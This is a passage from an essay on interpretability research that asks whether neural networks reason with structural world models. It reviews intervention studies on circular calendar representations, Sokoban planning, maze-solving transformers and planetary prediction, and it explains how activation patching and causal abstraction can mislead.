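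Moving two points can distinguish a network that averages from one that measures. If *b* is moved halfway between *c* and *d*, and *e* halfway between *f* and *a*, the two points are 180 degrees apart, so a network that measures arcs gives 30 minutes. The averaging table gives 25, the mean of the times from C to F (30), C to A (20), D to F (20) and D to A (30). A table with entries for many more positions would come closer to 30. With enough entries, the difference would matter little to anyone predicting the network's answers, though it would still matter to someone explaining how the network works.

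### One vector for many capitals

Most interventions on language models change one state at a time. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, came closer to editing a relation, the link between a country and its capital. They asked GPT2-Medium, a small language model, for the capital of Poland, and decoded the running total after each layer into the word the model would have predicted at that point. For several layers the top word was "Poland". At layer 19, the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, added a vector that changed the top word to "Warsaw".

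To test whether the vector would work for other countries, they gave the model a repeating string of random words and a country, such as "table mug free China". Nothing in the string suggests capitals, and the model would normally continue the pattern with "China". They then replaced the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 23 with vectors taken from an ordinary question about a capital. The model's top prediction became "Beijing".

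Across the countries that Merullo and colleagues tested, the intervention raised the correct capital from roughly the tenth most likely word to the third, but the capital came first only 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases the intervention had no real effect. The failure rate was about 20% for American states and their capitals. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had learned only weak associations for countries that seldom appear in text. Sometimes the model named an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of a similar intervention on a larger model, GPT-J, which continued a sentence about visiting Thailand with "Bangkok".

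If *f*(*x*) is the activation for *x*, *G* takes a country to its capital, and *g* adds the vector, these results are evidence that *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*G*(*x*)) holds roughly for some countries. A separate switch for each country wouldn't explain why one vector works for so many. The vector might instead be a general signal that makes the rest of the model look up a capital. But Merullo and colleagues had overwritten the feed-forward blocks in the last six layers, where earlier research suggests that models retrieve many of their facts. That makes a late look-up less likely, though attention was still running in those layers.

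The experiment provides evidence of what Williams calls causal sensitivity, but it is neither a crossed test nor a graded one. A graded test could measure, for each country, how closely the step from its activations to its capital's resembles the added vector, and then check whether the vector works better for countries where the resemblance is closer.

### Moving a day around its circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) studies circles similar to the one in the railway example. In the activations of two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles. The researchers asked the models questions such as what day is two days from Monday, using all 49 combinations of a day and an interval of one to seven days, and the corresponding 144 for months. Llama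 correctly answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions, and Mistral correctly answered 31 and 125.

They then edited the starting day by using a probe to read its position on the circle from the activations and replacing that position with the ideal one for a different day. They set everything else in the activations at that place in the question to its average, so that the model couldn't recover the original day from there. If the question asks for the day two days after Monday, moving Monday to Thursday's position should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In the early layers, these edits shifted the models' preferences almost as much as replacing all the activations with those for the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, was on average 2.58 points higher than the old answer's.

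This covers part of the crossed test, because Engels and colleagues judged the edited model against the correct answer for the new day. But they measured a shift in the model's preference, not how often it answered correctly. More importantly, each edit moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle, so a network that uses the circle only to tell the seven days apart would respond the same way.

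Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of one of these models, seems to do something close to that. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February, rather than going halfway around the circle of months.

The evidence came from patching activations from one question into another. When the researchers copied the part that held the result of 6 + 8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patches from sums into month questions worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. When the researchers patched from month questions into sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month.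 Patching could even recover a correct sum from a month question that the model had got wrong. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model may compute 30 and then fail to convert it to a month.

The model's mistakes also count against the idea that it measures arcs. For intervals of up to a year, it answered 82% of the month questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer went past December. A circle has no end, so we wouldn't expect a network that measured arcs to make more errors there.

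Given these findings, the edits to the circles don't show that this model uses the distances between months. Moving August to another month's position would change the answer anyway, because the model would start its sum from a different number. The patches don't show how the model converts August to 8, and if some layer computes the number from the angle, the arrangement of the months still matters at that step. The model also represents the sum on several circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by moving the activations around those circles, though they had to enlarge the radius tenfold. A structural claim about the model's arithmetic may therefore be more promising than one about its representation of the months.

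### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

Engels and colleagues also tested positions in Mistral that don't correspond to any day. They tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre and recorded which day scored highest. The angle largely determined the result. But recording only the highest-scoring day can't show whether the network measures the angle or picks the nearest day, because in both cases the result changes from one day to the next as the angle increases.

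Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, recorded all the probabilities. They fitted a smooth curve through the activations for each answer at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, then moved the activations along it in 50 small steps. As the activations moved from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. When the activations moved in a straight line across the inside of the curve instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve also predicted differences between the model's outputs better than straight-line distances did. The correlations were 0.99 for the curve and 0.89 for the straight line for days, 0.89 and 0.53 for months, and 0.999 and 0.36 for people's ages.

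This intervention on a whole geometry shows that the geometry at that layer is closely tied to what the model does. It doesn't show that a match with the calendar explains the model's success, because it compares the model only with itself. When we exchange *b* and *e* in the railway network, its answers still fit its circle perfectly, but eight of them are wrong. Averaging between neighbours would also produce the smooth change in probability.

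Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the smoothness depends on where one intervenes. Close to the output, a small change in the activations has a fairly direct effect on the probabilities. But when they moved the activations for a day's name around its circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps, hardly at all near each of the seven days and quickly in between. Several layers later, the activations at the end of the sentence were 3.7 times as sensitive to a small movement between days as to one at a day. The figure was 6.7 for Mistral and 1.3 for GPT-2 XL. This resembles the table that picks the nearest station, whose answers didn't change when *b* moved by 12 degrees.

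They also looked for something that the positions between days might represent. One candidate was time of day, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activations towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases about the weather did, and neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute at most, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Another candidate was uncertainty about the day. But when a sentence said that a flight was usually on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the two days.

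Gupta and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle over a continuous ring. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands why activations have these stable regions, and that the words for the days contribute to the effect, although a weaker version remained when they excluded those words from the output. Their results weaken the claim that the model represents points between days, but they don't establish that the arrangement of the seven days is useless, because snapping to the nearest day isn't a mistake when no day exists between Tuesday and Wednesday. The moved station, by contrast, was a fair test because the imaginary line had a right answer for it.

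Geography would allow a fairer test, since even a place far from any city belongs to a country. An experimenter could change a city's activations so that they encode the coordinates of an empty place whose nearest well-known city is across a border. A model that uses the coordinates as a location should output the country that contains the place. If it outputs the nearest city's country instead, it is probably using the coordinates only to tell cities apart.

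## Testing whether the network reasons with the model

A traveller who plans a detour by moving from one point on a map to another, and so draws a conclusion about the town, is doing what Swoyer called surrogative reasoning. A network that turns a city's coordinates into the name of a country may use a map without moving between points on it. A network reasons as the traveller does only if its own computation transforms the vehicle, the result guides the output, and the output is right to the extent that the transformation mirrors what would happen in the target.

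Suppose we ask a network where a passenger ends up after boarding at station B on the ring line, riding clockwise for twenty minutes and then for another ten. The right answer is E. A network that reasons with its circle turns the point for B by 120 degrees to D's position, and then by 60 degrees to E's. Another network might add the two times and look up "B, thirty minutes" in a list. We can distinguish them by editing the point after the first ride. If we move it from D's position to F's, the network that turns the point should answer A, and the one with the list should still answer E. Editing the starting point wouldn't distinguish them, because moving it from B to A changes the answer to D in both.

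We can test the mirroring by changing how far the point turns. If we make ten minutes turn the point by 120 degrees instead of 60, the network should give the answers that would be correct if the trains ran twice as fast.

### One edit and twelve steps

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a network to predict the motion of two discs that can collide in a flat arena. The network keeps a list of 192 numbers that it updates at each time step. At step 7, they changed these numbers to make the network continue as if one disc had a different horizontal or vertical velocity. They then let it run for twelve steps without new observations or further corrections, and compared the whole predicted trajectory with a simulator's.

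To design the edit, they gave the network pairs of histories that differed only in one disc's velocity at that step, and recorded how the 192 numbers differed. They took the few directions that accounted for most of these differences, and fitted a linear formula for how far to move along each, given the state of the discs and the requested change in velocity. The edit needed more than two directions, and four were enough.

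With the method fixed, they repeated the test on three newly trained networks. When neither the original nor the edited discs would collide, the edit passed every check in 87%, 100% and 71% of trials, and the 71% fell short of the standard they had set in advance. When the original discs would have collided, it passed in 91%, 92% and 97%. Leaving the network alone, editing the wrong disc or editing at the wrong time didn't produce the intended future, and random edits of the same size failed in all three networks.

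The trials with collisions are the most informative. The edit specifies only a velocity, so if the disc now arrives late or misses the other one, the network has to compute the consequences itself. The formula also worked in about 90% of trials where the experimenters changed both components of a disc's velocity at once, although they had fitted it only to single changes. The networks had trained on edited trajectories with single changes but none with double ones, so a separate switch for each velocity wouldn't explain this result.

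A similar test with positions was uninformative because the unedited prediction already counted as correct. When the experimenters shifted a disc slightly, the edited network's prediction passed the basic check in all three networks tested, but so did the predictions after a random edit and after no edit.

If this network has a structural world model of the discs, the part of the network that carries it is probably much larger than the four directions one has to edit. By Liu and Chen's measure, less than 3% of the edit's effect remained within those directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the other numbers. *Compact but Moving* (2026) likewise distinguishes a compact way to intervene on a network from a compact state that contains everything needed to predict what comes next.

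### Plans for pushing boxes

Engineers trained the network in that experiment to be a simulator, so it clearly made predictions. Predicting the effects of actions is more surprising in a network whose training rewarded only success at a game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied such a network playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

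Researchers studying a network that plays a box-pushing game counted it as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. One set of probes predicted, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second set predicted the player's own steps. Both did far better than probes on the raw board. The researchers then made the player stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the decoded plan became a better prediction of the player's later moves.

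To test whether the plans guided behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the probe's direction for a move onto that route. The table shows how often the player solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits that used random directions.

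| Edited layer | Player's route, probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results show that the decoded plans influence what the player does. They are weaker evidence that the network predicts consequences. The experimenters repeated the "never" edit at every step, and a player that merely avoided marked squares might also take the long route. Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates plans consists mainly of examples, such as a plan that changes after its first version runs into an obstacle.

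Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, provided much of what was missing by examining the weights of a similar network. Its activations form a stack of grids, each laid out like the board. In some grids, a high value at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. The weights connecting these grids pass the value on to the next square to the right, where the push would take the box. The equation for the ring line applies here too, since moving the activation and then reading off the square gives the same result as moving the box. Plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase its last few steps so another route can develop.

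The network's success depends on these grids. When the researchers erased what 59 of them had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of those 59 lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 other grids lowered it by 10.5%. After the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

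This is the best evidence so far of a network that reasons with a structural representation. However, its designers built in part of the structure by giving each square its own place in the activations and connecting neighbouring places. The network had to learn what a push does and how to use it, but not which squares are next to each other. A crossed test of the transformation would strengthen the case. If an experimenter changed the weights so that the network represented each push as moving a box two squares, its plans should fit a version of Sokoban in which boxes slide two squares.

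### A different maze

Transformers have no such built-in grid. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained two transformers on mazes written as text. The text lists the pairs of connected neighbouring squares, then gives a start and a goal, and the network writes out the path. The networks solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, early attention combines information about the two squares in each pair at the semicolon that follows it.

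The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections. They then switched on the feature for a connection the maze lacked and checked whether the network solved the maze as if the connection were there. It often did, although removing connections worked less well. In one network, additions succeeded in only 35% of cases. But that network couldn't handle longer lists of connections than it had trained on, so even this partial success let it use connections that it couldn't use when they were added to the text.

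Each successful edit changes one connection, and the network produces an entire route that fits the new maze. At a fork, the connections around the current square don't show which branch leads to the goal, so the network has to combine information about squares further away. Spies and colleagues didn't trace how the later layers do this. They have good evidence that the connections guide the route, but they don't have good evidence of a step-by-step transformation like the one in the Sokoban network. The connections are also easy to read from the text, so they wouldn't count as a learned world model under Li and colleagues' definition.

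Earlier maze studies show that this kind of use is easy to miss. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes work in which linear probes recovered a maze's connections from the activations at a single position. However, Spies and colleagues report that interventions based on such probes had failed. They suggest that some networks represent each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections, and that a single probe direction disturbs both.

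### Language models

The evidence for large language models is much thinner. The clearest case may come from Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B works out months by computing a sum. The model transforms a representation and uses the result, but the transformation corresponds to addition rather than to movement around the calendar.

In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, read a record of experiments on a simulated system, and a linear probe on its activations recovered substantial information about how the system worked. When the same model had to choose experiments itself, in a noisy and more complex system, an agent relying on its choices scored only 0.163 out of 1. The tasks are too different to prove that the model ignores the information the probe finds, but they show that decoding a mechanism from a model's activations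 doesn't guarantee that the model can use it well.

Other studies examine only what models output. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests whether language models can forecast events in simulated societies and predict the effects of interventions, using a game engine to determine the right answers. It describes current models as "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators". This gives reason to doubt that they reliably reason with a model of such societies, but it doesn't identify what is missing inside them.

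### After a detour

Detours are a natural test of whether a network can draw new conclusions, since a driver with a map can find a route from wherever she ends up. The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on directions through Manhattan differed greatly on this test. The one trained on shortest routes produced valid journeys only 66% of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced.

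That result is worse than it looks, because the network seems to have recovered from hardly any of the detours it met. Its training journeys average about 41 symbols, including the start and destination. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about two-thirds of journeys that long will contain no detour.

Another network, trained on random walks through the city, did far better. All its journeys were valid when each turn had a 10% chance of replacement, and 93% were valid even at 50%. Yet Vafa and colleagues presented this network's implied street map as their main example of incoherence. They generated journeys between 6,400 pairs of junctions and drew the streets those journeys would require. They kept the real junctions and added a false street only when real streets could not account for a journey. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and needed flyovers above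 other streets.

Occasional mistakes might have produced such a map even if the network's internal map was correct. To check, the researchers took correct journeys and changed turns at random, as often as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from these journeys was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes are a poor explanation for the first map.

But the researchers drew the impossible map, and the experiment doesn't show that the network contains it. The network may have no single map, or only accurate fragments of one. Or it may represent the streets correctly but sometimes misrepresent its current position, so that it gives directions that would make sense at a different junction. Random changes to single turns don't imitate that kind of mistake, because they leave the rest of the journey as it was.

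Patching could help separate these explanations. Suppose a detour brings the shortest-route network to a junction and its next directions are wrong. An experimenter could replace its activations there with those from an ordinary journey through the same junction to the same destination. If the directions became valid, the network would have had usable information about the streets but lost track of its position. If they stayed wrong, the problem would more likely lie in how it represents or uses the streets.

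### Which law does a network fall back on?

A network may also fail to apply what it has learned to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated sequences. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on small sets of examples for other tasks to see how it would generalise. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have treated planets alike when they had similar masses, relative positions and velocities, but it did this poorly.

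In the most striking test, they trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When they repeated the search on a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities as input, they recovered the right law every time.

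*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) summarises the result by saying that gravitational forces fail to emerge in the network's internal representations. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it tested what the network learned next, not what its activations contained. Predicting positions also doesn't require a model of forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them, and a network could have a good structural model of the ellipses without modelling the forces.

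The comparison with the better-informed predictor is also somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so even a physicist would struggle to infer that mass, and therefore the force, from the planet's positions alone. This may explain part of the failure, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the formula omits distance, which one can calculate from the positions.

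The Othello results show that a network can use a state for one task but not for another. In their earlier study, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games mostly predicted the same next moves after different openings that led to the same board. In the later study, they gave networks new tasks that depended on the board and scored how consistently the networks treated lists of moves that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of one that started from random weights. The edits to Othello-GPT's board are still good evidence that it uses the board to predict moves, but we can't assume that the network will use the same representation when it is trained further.

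### How partial a model may be

One reply to these failures is that a partial model is still a model. Spies and colleagues require a world model to preserve the structure of the network's environment only as far as the network's tasks need it. A passenger who never leaves the train doesn't need a map that shows streets, and it would be odd to say she has no map just because a taxi driver couldn't use hers.

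The reply is sound as long as its defender says in advance which parts are missing. Otherwise, the defender can keep excluding whatever the network gets wrong until only what it gets right remains. In one of the experiments by Vafa and colleagues, a network retrained to report the Othello board sometimes got squares wrong, but its mistaken boards often had the same legal moves as the real ones. In those cases, it had apparently recovered enough of the board to find the legal moves. That could still be a partial model of the board. But if a network distinguished boards only by their legal moves, its supposed model would contain only the answers it had to give, so the network couldn't use it to work out those answers.

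A partial model should also fail in a predictable pattern. Suppose a network on the ring line turns its point correctly from every station to the next, except from F to A, and never recovers from that mistake. We ask where a passenger will be after riding clockwise for one to five stops from each station, which makes thirty questions. The network will answer five of the six one-stop questions correctly, four of the two-stop questions, and so on down to one of the five-stop questions, for a total of fifteen. A network that had memorised fifteen of the thirty journeys could get the same score, but we would have no reason to expect its mistakes to fall on exactly the journeys that pass from F to A.

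An experimenter could test the claim that the network has a partial map of Manhattan by using one set of journeys to find the streets it gets wrong, then predicting which new detours it will fail to recover from. If the failures cluster on routes that need those streets, and the network handles unfamiliar routes elsewhere, its map is probably incomplete or wrong in places. If the failures are scattered over routes made up entirely of streets it handled correctly before, the claim that it reasons with even a partial map becomes much harder to defend.

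## How interventions can mislead

Much of the evidence that a network uses a world model comes from editing its activations and seeing what changes. But an edit may produce the predicted answer in a network that never uses a world model, or have no effect on a network that depends on one.

### Activations that no input produces

Suppose the ring-line network's circle has a radius of 1, with the point for A at (1, 0) and the point for B at (0.5, 0.87). An experimenter who copies only the first number from A's activations into B's gets (1, 0.87). This point is 1.32 from the centre, outside the circle, and in a direction that matches no station. Training did not push the later layers towards any particular response to such a point, so their output may reveal little about how they use the circle.

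In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that copying single coordinates from one activation to another will eventually produce activations outside the normal set, unless that set fills a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also found that three common intervention methods all moved activations outside their usual range. Some edits are very large. Feucht and colleagues enlarged the radius of the circles a model uses to represent numbers tenfold, and other researchers have multiplied a feature by as much as fifteen.

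An unusual activation is harmless if the later layers ignore what is unusual about it, but it can mislead if it switches on part of the network that normally stays off. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a layer holds four numbers, (*p*, *q*, *r*, *s*). Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network outputs "A" if any of them is active. The third unit is active only when *p* + *q* is greater than *r* + *s*, which never happens for these inputs.

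To turn a B into an A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Since *p* + *q* is now 1 and *r* + *s* is 0.5, the third unit switches on and the network outputs "A", as the experimenter predicted. But the two units that respond to real A inputs stay off, so the edit produced the answer through a route the network never normally uses.

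One control replaces the edited activations with the nearest mixture of real class-A activations, here (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The network then no longer outputs "A". This control is imperfect because no input produces the mixture either, and on a circle a mixture of two opposite stations would lie at the centre. It is safer to compare the edited activations with those from real inputs and to check which later units switch on.

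Grant and colleagues also recommend testing each edit in varied contexts, because an edit that seems harmless in one may change the network's behaviour in another. In their artificial tasks, edits chosen to keep activations close to normal transferred better to new classes than edits chosen only for producing the right output. They caution that staying close to normal activations reduces the risk but does not remove it.

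### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related false positive. Take a network that copies a number *x* using three hidden units. The first and third units hold *x*, and the second is always 0. The output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit),

so only the third unit normally matters. For *x* = 1 the units hold (1, 0, 1), and for a donor with *x* = 5 they hold (5, 0, 5).

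Now suppose an experimenter suspects that the sum of the first two units carries the number. She patches this sum from the donor, raising it from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each unit. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which seems to confirm her suspicion. But the third unit carries the number, and it still holds 1. The sum varies on real inputs only because the first unit does, and the first unit has no effect on the output. The patch changed the output by also changing the second unit, which never varies on real inputs.

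Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They report a real case in GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the station, and Tom gave a ticket to", the model should continue with "Anna". A patch in one layer seemed to control which name the model preferred, although earlier research had found that this layer contributed very little to the task.

Makelov et al. (2023) test for such illusions by splitting the patched direction into a part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights and a part that does. If the finding is sound, patching only the second part should work about as well as patching the whole direction. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to the third unit of the copying network, which both sides agree is the right one. Only 20% of the effect remains,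 compared with 40% for the misleading direction, so in this network the wrong direction does better on the test. If we first rescale the remaining part to length one, both directions keep their full effect, and the test still can't distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The model normally completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly, but the patches made it give the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the patch shifted the model's preference between the two names.

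Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion", because the patches reveal real facts about the network. That is true, but the claim that a network uses a map is about how it processes ordinary inputs, and on those the second unit does nothing. Makelov and colleagues are therefore right that such patches can mislead, even if their test is unreliable.

Measuring how unusual the activations are doesn't solve the problem either. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest activation an input could produce, while the misleading patch is only 2.45 away. A better clue is that the misleading patch sets the second unit to 2, when it is otherwise always 0. In a larger network, the dormant direction may not line up with a single unit, so an experimenter has to look for directions along which activations never vary on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues also describe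 a successful case, in which they found a direction in the running total and confirmed its role with experiments that tested more than its effect on the output.

### Changing too much

An edit that keeps activations within their usual range may still change more than the intended property. If swapping two stations also changes whether the network treats the question as one about times or fares, we can't conclude anything about the circle from a wrong answer.

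*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes scoring edits on two measures. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the intended property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. An experimenter can estimate both with separate probes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) defines selectivity as

1 − (change in the probe's probabilities) / (largest possible change).

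Suppose a probe gives a 90% probability that a question is about times, and 60% after the edit. The change is 0.3 and the largest possible change is 0.9, so the selectivity is about 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

With perfect completeness, the edit in our example has a reliability of 0.8. Because reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, an edit that leaves the activations alone scores zero. Its selectivity is perfect, but its completeness is zero.

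There is often a trade-off between changing a property completely and leaving other properties intact. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that more powerful interventions may make the intended change more complete but also cause more collateral damage. Scoring edits on both measures can help an experimenter choose between them, but the scores depend on probes, and a probe may read a copy of the property that the network doesn't use. An edit could therefore score 1 on both measures and still leave everything that affects the answer unchanged. It also helps to check directly whether the edited network still does well on questions that shouldn't depend on the property.

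### Edits that seem to do nothing

Suppose the ring-line network holds two copies of its circle, and its later layers use the second whenever the first is missing. Erasing either copy leaves all fifteen answers correct, so an experimenter who erased them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use a circle. Something similar happens in language models. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that when they ablated one component, later components that were normally inactive could compensate. Li and colleagues repeated their edits to Othello-GPT at later layers for a similar reason.

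Editing all the suspected copies together guards against a false negative. But larger edits are more likely to cause damage or produce unusual activations, which can increase the risk of a false positive. Researchers can check the experiment by replacing a whole layer's activations, at every position, with those from another question. If the answer doesn't change, the experiment probably has a fault.

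An experimenter may also edit the right activations but misunderstand how they encode the quantities. Suppose a network uses two quantities, *p* and *q*, but one unit holds *p* + *q* and another holds *p* − *q*. In the original question *p* = 3 and *q* = 1, so the units hold 4 and 2. In the donor question *p* = 5 and *q* = 2, so they hold 7 and 3. The experimenter wants to change *p* to 5 and leave *q* at 1. If she copies only the first unit from the donor, the units hold 7 and 2, which means *p* = 4.5 and *q* = 2.5. Both values are wrong, although the network uses both quantities. To change *p* alone, she has to set the units to 6 and 4.

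*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a real network that saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the pairs matched. They matched if both pairs contained two identical objects or both contained two different ones. Researchers couldn't match the steps of this comparison to separate groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the activations. Searching for how a network encodes such steps can therefore reveal structure that a fixed choice of neurons would miss, but it is difficult to decide how much freedom to allow the search.

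### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model, such as an algorithm with a few variables, correctly describes a more complicated system. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers have applied it to weather patterns and human brains as well as neural networks. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network so that intervening on a variable and intervening on its matching part have corresponding effects.

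An algorithm for the task with two pairs can have three variables:

- *L* is "yes" if the objects in the first pair are the same.
- *R* is "yes" if the objects in the second pair are the same.
- *C*, the answer, is "yes" if *L* and *R* agree.

Suppose both pairs in a question consist of identical objects. Then *L*, *R* and *C* are all "yes". In the donor question, the objects in the second pair differ, so *R* is "no". If we copy the donor's value of *R* into the algorithm, its answer becomes "no". The network should also answer "no" when we replace the activations that we have matched to *R* with the donor's. For the algorithm to describe the network fully, they must agree for every exchange of this kind. We can write the condition as

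τ(network after edit *i*) = algorithm after edit ω(*i*),

where τ translates the network's state into values of the variables, and ω translates an edit to the network into an edit to the algorithm. The equation resembles the one for reasoning on the ring line, since acting and then translating must give the same result as translating and then acting. In practice, researchers report the share of exchanges after which the network gives the algorithm's answer, or interchange intervention accuracy.

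The result depends heavily on which translations we permit. A second network, adapted from a circuit that Geiger and colleagues discuss, has two units. The first holds *L* and the second holds the final answer. Only the second is connected to the output, nothing reads the first, and no unit holds *R*. We can still define *R* as "yes" whenever the two units agree, because this always gives the right value.

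With this definition, the network passes the test. Suppose everything is "yes", and we want to change *L* to "no" while keeping *R* at "yes". We have to set both units to "no" so that the two units still agree. The network then outputs "no", as the algorithm would. But the network never compared *L* with *R* during the test. Our translation computed the new answer and wrote it into the unit connected to the output.

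### Any algorithm, almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is very general. They allow an experimenter to recode a layer's activations with any function that can be reversed, edit the recoded numbers, and convert them back. They then prove that any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, provided that four other conditions hold:

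- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, for the algorithm's variables to fit.

The match is easy to obtain under these conditions. The activations still contain everything about the input, so a sufficiently flexible recoding can compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. For each answer, there are activations that would produce it, so the recoding can also turn the result into activations that give the answer the algorithm requires.

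Sutter and colleagues also found such recodings in practice. On the task with two pairs, rotations gave much lower accuracy in a small network's third layer than in earlier layers. Flexible recodings removed this difference, so it may not show where the network held the variables. They reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, they reached 100% on untrained language models, which can't do the task.

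The experimental results are less general than the theorem. One algorithm, which copied the first object before working out the answer, stayed near 50% accuracy whichever recoding Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect that their recodings weren't flexible enough. A recoding also failed when they tested it on sentences with names that weren't in the data used to fit it.

This is the same problem as with the mugs on the shelf. Newman's objection required only enough objects, whereas the theorem also requires a network that preserves its inputs and can produce the right outputs. But a network can meet these extra conditions without using the algorithm's intermediate steps. Interventions were supposed to separate correspondences that a network uses from those that merely exist, and they can't do this if the experimenter is free to choose the correspondence that makes the interventions succeed.

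### What should constrain the mapping

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under simple definitions of computation, almost any physical object counts as running almost any program. They are nevertheless inclined to accept even a strange mapping if we care only about one precisely defined task, because we can use it to control the network through the algorithm's variables.

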